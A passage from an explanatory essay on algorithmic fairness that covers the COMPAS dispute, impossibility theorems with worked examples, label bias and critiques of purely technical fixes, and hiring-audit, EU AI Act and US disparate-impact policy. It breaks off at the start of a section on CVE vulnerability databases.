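ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, cited the bottom row, arguing that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. The company, later renamed equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. ProPublica answered that the ratings were wrong about equally often for both groups, but tended to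 overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate that of white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and reliability figures above are therefore too high, but the error hardly affects the two middle rows.

### Why the error rates could not all match

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if a positive prediction is equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, their error rates cannot all be equal. Her proof needs four quantities for each group:

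- p, the base rate;
- FNR, the false negative rate, or share of reoffenders the tool misses;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, or share of higher-risk ratings that prove right;
- FPR, the false positive rate, or share of non-reoffenders the tool rates higher risk.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

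FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in each of two groups a tool misses 40% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are right. If one group reoffends at a higher rate, the tool must wrongly flag a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders. More generally, if the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right) and the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders missed) are the same in both groups but the reoffending rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

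| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

This gap appears even if the records are perfect and nobody is prejudiced. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, the tool would have to miss 74% of the group's reoffenders. The tool could instead miss 40% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 25% of non-reoffenders in both groups, but then 71% of flags would be correct in group A and 51% in group B.

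Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, while staying equally reliable for both groups, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She suggested that letting reliability differ between the groups may sometimes be better. But the identity does not make the whole gap in false positive rates inevitable. If the tool had missed 48% of reoffenders in both groups, with its reliability unchanged, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been roughly a third instead of 45%.

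The size of the gap matters most when a high score brings a penalty. If a higher-risk rating added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who did not (12 months × the 21-point gap). Real sentencing is less mechanical, so this example illustrates the effect of the errors rather than estimating what happened in Florida.

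### The companion theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

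A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so with base rates of 50% and 30%,

0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5
0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one and other solutions exist. One is to give everybody the same score, which treats the groups alike but doesn't help anyone decide.

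The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. Hiding group membership from the model does not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, removing all information about the group from a model's features, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything useful for predicting the outcome.

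### Bias that the records cannot reveal

These calculations treat the recorded outcome as the true one. But ProPublica and Northpointe could count only arrests, and many offences never lead to one. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the records contain label bias, which may be impossible to detect from the records alone.

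Suppose the records show an offence for 20% of one group and 10% of another.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offenders | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| If the records are complete | 200 offended | 100 offended |
| If police missed half of group D's offenders | 200 offended | 200 offended |

Both explanations fit the records, and they can fit every other column in the dataset equally well. A better statistical test or a larger sample of the same records would not distinguish between them.

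The difference matters for any fairness measure that uses the outcome. If the records are incomplete, an audit could understate how many of group D's offenders a tool misses. Similarly, wrong ratings could hide capable women whom the hiring firm's model passed over.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much label bias would overturn a finding. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that only white defendants had unrecorded offences. If unrecorded reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS might fail a standard calibration test, depending on those people's scores. At 7%, it might fail regardless of their scores. A risk score they built from Pennsylvania data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but 1,001 unrecorded reoffenders among 31,607 white offenders could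 account for that.

They also tested the idea that the gaps in COMPAS's error rates only reflect different rates of offending. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being recorded, the two groups' true rates would have been equal. Yet for most ways of distributing those people across the risk scores, the gaps in error rates grew. These calculations show how fragile the findings are, but they cannot establish whether the unrecorded offenders exist.

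Evidence from outside the records can make one explanation more plausible. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for these offenses. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor. Using a survey also requires assuming that both groups answer equally honestly.

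Without such evidence, analysts have to assume how the data relate to the world. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, contrast two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the records accurately reflect the qualities that matter, so it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, so a gap between their records is an error to correct, and equal outcomes between groups are appropriate. Some people hold "we're all equal" as a moral position. They accept that the gap is real but believe it should not count against people, because circumstances beyond their control caused it.

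Either assumption can do harm if it is wrong. In the example, trusting the records would penalise group C for being policed more thoroughly. If the difference is real, equalising outcomes would treat some members of group D as riskier than they are, or some members of group C as safer. Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions are also extremes, since a recorded gap may be partly real and partly an error.

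### How often approximate fairness is possible

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and reliability that satisfy Chouldechova's identity when each may differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. With COMPAS's base rates, for example, a tool could have these results:

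| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk ratings that are right | 65% | 60% |
| Reoffenders missed | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 23% |

The figures for white defendants are close to COMPAS's real ones, but the tool would miss a much larger share of Black reoffenders than COMPAS, which missed 28%.

Bell and colleagues then took five real datasets and looked for lists of people that met their fairness limits without lowering reliability. Some results were:

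| Prediction and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked (share of everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, four racial groups | 42% to 50% | All |
| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban pupils | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian-language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | None |

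The last row shows that even a gap of six points can be too much when the outcome is rare. The search also used the known outcomes to assemble each list, so it proves that a fair list existed, but not that a model could have found it in advance from people's features.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusts the outputs of actual models and reports making selection rates, error rates and reliability more equal across groups at the same time, with little loss of performance. People must still judge how large a remaining gap is tolerable. False positive rates of 2% and 7% differ by only five points, but one group suffers the error three and a half times as often.

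### How large the trade-off is in practice

Improving one fairness measure may reduce accuracy very little. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers mental health outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for American teachers raising money online. Each programme could reach only a limited number of cases. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group.

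Before the change, the Kansas models identified a 40% to 100% larger share of the white people in need than of the Black people in need. Afterwards, the shares were nearly equal. In all four settings, the proportion of selected cases that were truly in need changed by no more than one percentage point. The researchers chose the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later data, as a real programme would have to. The result is compatible with the theorems because the researchers equalised only one kind of error and let the other measures differ.

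### Better data and different decisions

More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict itself. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, add up a model's gaps in calibration and in average scores, giving more weight to gaps where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome and scores that are calibrated overall, they prove that the total equals

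mean squared error × (group A's share of reoffenders − group A's share of non-reoffenders).

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, group A supplies 500 of the 800 reoffenders (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 non-reoffenders (41.7%), a difference of 0.208 as a proportion. If each person's score is the reoffending rate among everyone with the same rating, the mean squared error is 0.213. The total is 0.213 × 0.208, or 0.044, and halving the error would halve the total. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. In tests on the COMPAS data, standard fixes tended to do this, and they also increased the total by making predictions less accurate. A low total does not guarantee fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

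Adding or rebalancing data does not necessarily remove bias. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) warns that collecting more records can mislead when the labels are biased. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which test employers directly.

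Changing what the model predicts can also help. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case where the outcome is a matter of degree and imperfect scores satisfy both calibration and balance, even though the groups' averages differ. But their example is artificial, and they prove that calibration and balance still conflict under fairly ordinary conditions.

An organisation can also change what it does with a score. If a high score leads to detention, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have reoffended, but if it leads to treatment or support, a false negative means that someone who needed help does not get it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore suggests equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads.

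These suggestions depend on a view about which mistakes are worse, and that view has to come from outside the dataset. The same is true of a decision about how large a gap to accept, or a belief about how completely the police record offences. Once people have settled these questions, technical work can help a great deal, as changing the cut-offs did in Kansas.

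## The case for ethical and social analysis, and the objections to it

In the Kansas outreach programme, changing the cut-offs worked because someone had first decided that the programme should reach the same share of people in need in every group. Critics of purely technical fixes generalise from cases like this. Their argument has four premises:

1. A fix needs a target, meaning a statement of what a fair result would be.
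2. Choosing the target is a value judgement.
3. The harm a model does depends on the institution that uses it.
4. The people it affects know things that the dataset leaves out.

If all four premises are true, a developer needs ethical and social analysis, as well as the data and the model, to make a good fix. But some of the premises could be false even if others are true, and some have better support than others.

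### Testing the premises

Every fix has a target, even if its designers never state one. Reweighting the hiring records, for example, treats equal ratings for men and women as correct. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that their motivations were often vague or inconsistent, and that the proposed techniques matched those motivations poorly. It recommends that researchers say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. A researcher who aims to remove gender bias from word embeddings has specified none of this, while one who aims to stop a résumé-sorting program from ranking women lower for technical jobs has specified most of it. The second aim also suggests a test that the designers of the word-embedding edit did not run.

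People can do some useful work without agreeing on what fairness means. Adding women's records to the heart-attack model's training data helped women, and hardly anyone would object to it. But aiming for accuracy is also a choice, and it can be the wrong one, as it was for the health-care algorithm that predicted cost.

The theorems rule out some combinations of fairness measures without ranking the rest, and it follows almost directly that choosing a target involves values. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, give an example from hiring. If a résumé screen wrongly passes a candidate, the employer does a little extra work, but if it wrongly rejects one, that person loses the chance at the job. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) adds that presenting the choice as a trade-off to solve with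 mathematics makes it look more settled than it is.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that forcing a model to satisfy a popular fairness measure can hurt the group it was meant to protect. They say developers should instead estimate risk as accurately as possible and set cut-offs by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Developers would then not have to choose between fairness measures, but someone would still have to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. A better objection to the case for ethical and social analysis is that a legislature may already have made that decision. The need for a judgement gives no special authority to ethicists, social scientists or engineers.

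Whether the institution using a product matters is partly an empirical question, and there is good evidence that it does. Rite Aid, for example, chose to use face recognition mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. But some defects are present wherever a product is used. A face analysis program that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women will serve nearly every buyer badly, and its maker can correct it once for all buyers.

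The last premise is the weakest as a general claim. Affected people sometimes do know what a dataset omits, as when local readers in Chicago recognised rap lyrics that outsiders would have taken for threats. But in the health-care case, patients could not have known that their scores understated their needs, and researchers found out only by comparing tens of thousands of records. Affected people also disagree with one another, and those with time to attend a consultation may not be typical.

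### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps", or ways in which fairness research goes wrong by leaving out the social setting. They criticize the field's general method rather than individual papers, most of which they consider "excellent on their own terms".

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a risk tool recommends detaining 30 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges release 12 of the 30 in one group but only 3 of the 30 in the other. The courts then detain 18% of one group and 27% of the other, although the tool recommended the same rate for both. Something like this may have happened in Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory before trial in 2011. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the recommendation for lenient bail more often for Black defendants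 than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) no effect of mandatory risk assessment on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends, so it is unclear how much the overrides mattered overall.

Developers fall into the portability trap when they move a fix to a setting it doesn't suit. Programmers value reusable code, and standard software lets them use the same classifier to predict reoffending, loan defaults and job performance. Some researchers have designed a "fair wrapper" for any classifier. Selbst and colleagues compare the problem to lighting equipment designed in France that failed in West Africa because its engineers had not considered how villages there shared generators or paid for electricity. Moving a fix from one protected attribute to another carries a similar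 risk. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that sexism and anti-Black racism both count as "group fairness" problems, although different laws and social processes have sustained them.

The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, but a table of outcomes would look the same in both cases. The 80% rule in US employment law, which compares selection rates, is only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can answer that its hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. A program that only keeps the ratio of selection rates above 0.8 does not address these later steps.

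A new tool can also change the people and values around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. A score can also shift a court's goals. Selbst and colleagues list seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only how dangerous a person is, and judges may give dangerousness more weight because it comes as a number. A tool's effects can also fade. Stevenson found that Kentucky's law changed how judges set bail and slightly increased releases, but that the judges drifted back to their old habits.

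The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best remedy may involve no model. Courts use risk tools partly to predict who will miss a hearing. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested a redesigned summons form and text-message reminders in New York City. These changes cut missed appearances by 13% to 21% and required no predictions about individuals. Some humanities scholars go further and question whether certain technologies should exist at all, a tradition that *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) describes as "ethical refusal."

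The traps are more useful for explaining a failure than for deciding when to stop adding context. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge, alongside the technical ones, which is modest enough to be practical. They also say there should be "heavy resistance" to introducing the technology in a setting that is too complex to model. That advice assumes that existing practice is the safer default. If nobody can model a courtroom well enough to trust a tool in it, it may be just as hard to show that judges do better without one.

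### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the theorems seem so restrictive because researchers look at one decision in isolation. In this approach, which he calls formal fairness, researchers take the groups' different base rates and the consequences of a high score as given, then ask how to distribute the errors. He proposes substantive fairness instead, in which they ask why the base rates differ and whether a high score needs to have such serious consequences.

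In an earlier example, a tool wrongly flagged 40% of the people in group A who would not reoffend and 17% of those in group B. If a flag means 60 days in jail, people who would not reoffend lose an average of 24 days each in group A and 10 in group B. If the court instead reserves detention for a few exceptional cases and responds to most flags with a reminder or help with transport, the error rates stay the same but most of the harm disappears. Green applies his approach to pretrial reform in a similar way. He doesn't reject formal methods, but he wants reformers to decide first whether those methods suit the problem.

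But a developer can rarely change bail law. Until a legislature does, courts will keep detaining people, and choosing a less harmful cut-off may be the only improvement available. Green also starts from an explicit commitment to social justice, so people who reject his account of what justice requires have less reason to accept his method. The observation that unequal errors do less harm when the stakes are lower doesn't depend on that commitment.

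### Whether bias lies in the data

In June 2020, a public argument about the source of bias began after PULSE, a program for sharpening heavily pixelated portraits, turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a sharp image of a white man. PULSE, released by researchers at Duke University, searches through the faces that an image generator can draw until it finds one that would look like the pixelated input if shrunk.

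Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the generator was trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that training the same system on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written the audit of commercial face analysis, replied: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun answered that he was discussing this one system and had never said data was the only cause. He soon left Twitter for a time.

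LeCun was probably right that different training pictures would have produced different faces, but the data was not the whole explanation. The Verge reported that the artist Mario Klingemann had used the same generator with a different search method and obtained non-white faces from the same pixelated image. PULSE searches only among typical faces, which may turn a majority in the data into a near-certainty in the output, much as the cooking model did. Gebru's criticism also went beyond the source of the skew. PULSE invents a person who doesn't exist, so a police officer who treated its output as a likeness could accuse an innocent person of any race, even if the training set were more varied.

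In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argues that blaming the data excuses the people who design models. Compression and privacy protection can both reduce accuracy for rare groups, as described earlier, and so can the choice of how long or how fast to train. She also argues that developers can't fully balance a dataset of millions of examples, because nobody can label every sensitive attribute in it, so changing the model's design may be easier.

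### The case against relying on social analysis

Some opponents accept that values matter but think algorithms make discrimination easier to deal with. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that a recruiter who rejects a woman may hide the reason or not know it, but a court can examine an algorithm's training data and the outcome its designers chose to predict. The court can also rerun the model with one fact changed, which is impossible with a recruiter.

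In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), members of the same group trained a model on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to estimate how much prediction could improve on judges' decisions. In their simulation, following the model could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without changing the number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Following it could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Critics who compare algorithms only with perfect fairness, rather than with judges, miss such gains.

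Both arguments depend on conditions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms become transparent only if the law makes organisations keep and disclose the relevant records. In the Workday case, the records the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages. The bail study simulated a court that followed the model, but judges in Kentucky often did not, so whether the gains would appear in practice depends partly on how judges act.

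Developers can usually build several models that are about equally accurate but may treat groups quite differently. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lenders, employers and landlords should have a legal duty to look for the less discriminatory ones. In the hiring firm example, a different model could make as many mistakes as the original, 40 in 200, and still pass the 80% test.

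| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 (48 rated good) | 54 (47 rated good) |
| Women selected | 40 (32 rated good) | 46 (33 rated good) |
| Wrong predictions | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Women's selection rate divided by men's | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictions that are right | 80% of men, 80% of women | 87% of men, 72% of women |

This is an improvement for anyone concerned about selection rates, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. But the predictions are now less reliable for women than for men, so the firm still has to decide which measure matters more. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas reach a similar conclusion in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). They find that a purely numerical definition has problems, partly because a model that looks better on past data may not be better on new cases. They also conclude that the law will have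 to rely on some standard of reasonableness.

Others complain that social analysis is vague, slow or partisan. The first complaint has some force, because an engineer can check whether an error rate fell, but there is no agreed way to check whether a team has centred its work on the experiences of affected communities, as Blodgett and colleagues recommend. Two competent analysts could study the same court and give opposite advice. Slowness also matters if a simple fix would help people in the meantime, as the new label for the health-care algorithm might have done.

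The charge of partisanship has become official policy in the United States. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. As an example of the problem, it cited an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Defenders of social analysis answer that leaving a skew alone is also a choice that benefits some people and harms others. They are correct, but this doesn't show that their own choice is better. Keeping the descriptive work separate helps, because people who disagree about what should be done can still check how often judges override a tool, or whether equally sick patients get different scores.

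### Documentation, impact assessments and participation

If ethical and social analysis is worth requiring alongside technical fixes, it should change what developers and institutions do. There is little evidence on whether it does, and the most encouraging evidence comes from small tasks.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset should come with answers to standard questions about why and how it was collected, who is in it and what it should not be used for. Karen Boyd tested the idea with 23 machine-learning engineers in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). All of them thought aloud while working on a deliberately problematic dataset, and the 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. This suggests that documentation can draw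 attention to a problem, but the study was small and did not follow any product into use.

In practice, people often leave such documents incomplete. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact and bias, received the smallest share of the text. Popular datasets may attract more careful authors, so the figures do not show that good documentation causes downloads.

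An organisation writes an impact assessment before it uses a system, describing whom the system could harm and how the organisation will respond. Canada has required federal departments to complete one for automated decisions since 2020. Departments answer a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The published answers record what a department expected, but readers can't tell from them how the system would have differed without the questionnaire.

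*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes a more detailed case. Amsterdam wanted a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted experts, tested for bias and presented the plan to its Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates. The first model wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migration background, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the reweighted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also showed no clear advantage over caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

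The council had opposed the project on principle because its members did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway and stopped after seeing the results. Consulting the council revealed an objection that no bias test would have revealed, but the pilot's results seem to have done more to end the project.

Participation can have more influence when participants get real power. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe their work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would choose who gets a delivery, and the system counted each model's choice as a vote on where a donation should go. Lee and colleagues report that this improved the distribution of food and people's view of the process. But a charity with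 a shared goal is an easier setting for this than a court or an employer. Delgado and colleagues found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that most projects only consult people, and few let them make design decisions.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City has been testing compulsory auditing since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must get an independent audit of the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity and for combinations of them. The example firm would have to publish a ratio of 0.67 for women. The law doesn't require the firm to act on that figure, and the audit need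 not cover age or disability.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, each less than 5% of the employers checked. The true compliance rate is unknown because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, believes the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law.

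Enforcement has not resolved this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. An employer also has a reason to keep a poor ratio private, because rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500. The law's record therefore covers only a narrow, weakly enforced audit and doesn't show whether a stricter one would reduce bias.

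### European duties on data and rights

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns parts of the case for social analysis into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include software that sorts CVs and some uses of credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

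These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for most such uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect three days after its publication on 24 July. A high-risk system on the market before its deadline generally does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. In 2028, an employer could therefore still be using an older CV-sorting program that no one has checked under Article 10.

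European law has permitted checks for bias before requiring them. Data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation has special protection, which makes it hard to measure how a model treats different groups. The new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require users of high-risk systems, or developers and users of all other systems, to check for bias.

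Article 27 requires an organisation to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. This comes close to what Selbst and colleagues want, because the assessment covers the institution as well as the model. But the duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, and not to ordinary private employers. It also doesn't require organisations to consult the people affected. The 2026 amendments let organisations reuse parts of their data-protection assessments and require the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. These changes will save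 work, but they may also encourage organisations to fill in the form without much thought.

Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. People who want stronger protection object to the delay for a different reason: there will be no evidence of how the rights assessment works in practice until at least 2028.

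### US federal policy on disparate impact

US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal doctrine that best fits inherited bias. Under this doctrine, a practice can be illegal if it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended that. A model trained on prejudiced ratings usually fits this description, because the firm that uses it may have no wish to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing the doctrine as low a priority as possible, and during 2026 several removed it from their rules.

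In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated its "effects test" as of 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). At least two lawsuits challenge the rule, the later one filed by one of the country's oldest civil rights groups, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* does not report a decision in either. Lenders can still be liable for intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy.

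Other agencies made similar changes for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact provisions (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July and now counts a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). A final rule from the health department does the same under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Private citizens have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so enforcement was left to these agencies. The health-care algorithm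 did not use race and its makers apparently meant no harm, so a complaint about a similar tool would now be hard to bring under that law.

Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can withdraw its 1978 guidelines, which contain the 80% rule and explain how employers can show that a test is job-related. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, and the National Law Review lists projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the withdrawal to take effect. Applicants could still sue without the guidelines, but employers and courts would have less guidance on how large a gap between groups is suspicious.

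The data needed to find such gaps may also shrink. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers summarise the race and sex of their staff. The vote was two to one, and the reports remain compulsory until the commission issues a final rule, as Seyfarth explains. On 24 July, by contrast, the EU published the law that makes it easier for companies to use sensitive data to look for bias.

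State law and some federal law still cover unintentional discrimination. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised lenders in the spring not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they remained liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing group that supports them. A company that sells one model nationwide may therefore have to test it for unequal effects, even where its federal regulator no longer asks it to.

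## Why security vulnerability databases leave bias out

Computer security has a public system for getting organisations to deal with known defects. A researcher who finds a defect can request an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international programme that has issued them since 1999. The identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788, points to a public record of the defect and the products that contain it. A biased model almost never qualifies for an identifier, because the programme's definition of a vulnerability covers only harm to security.

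### How an identifier leads to action

The programme authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign identifiers and publish the records. Many are software makers that cover their own products, and others include research groups and national security teams. Their number grew from 24 in 2016 to more than 400, according to the CVE Program. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 records for 2025 and a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

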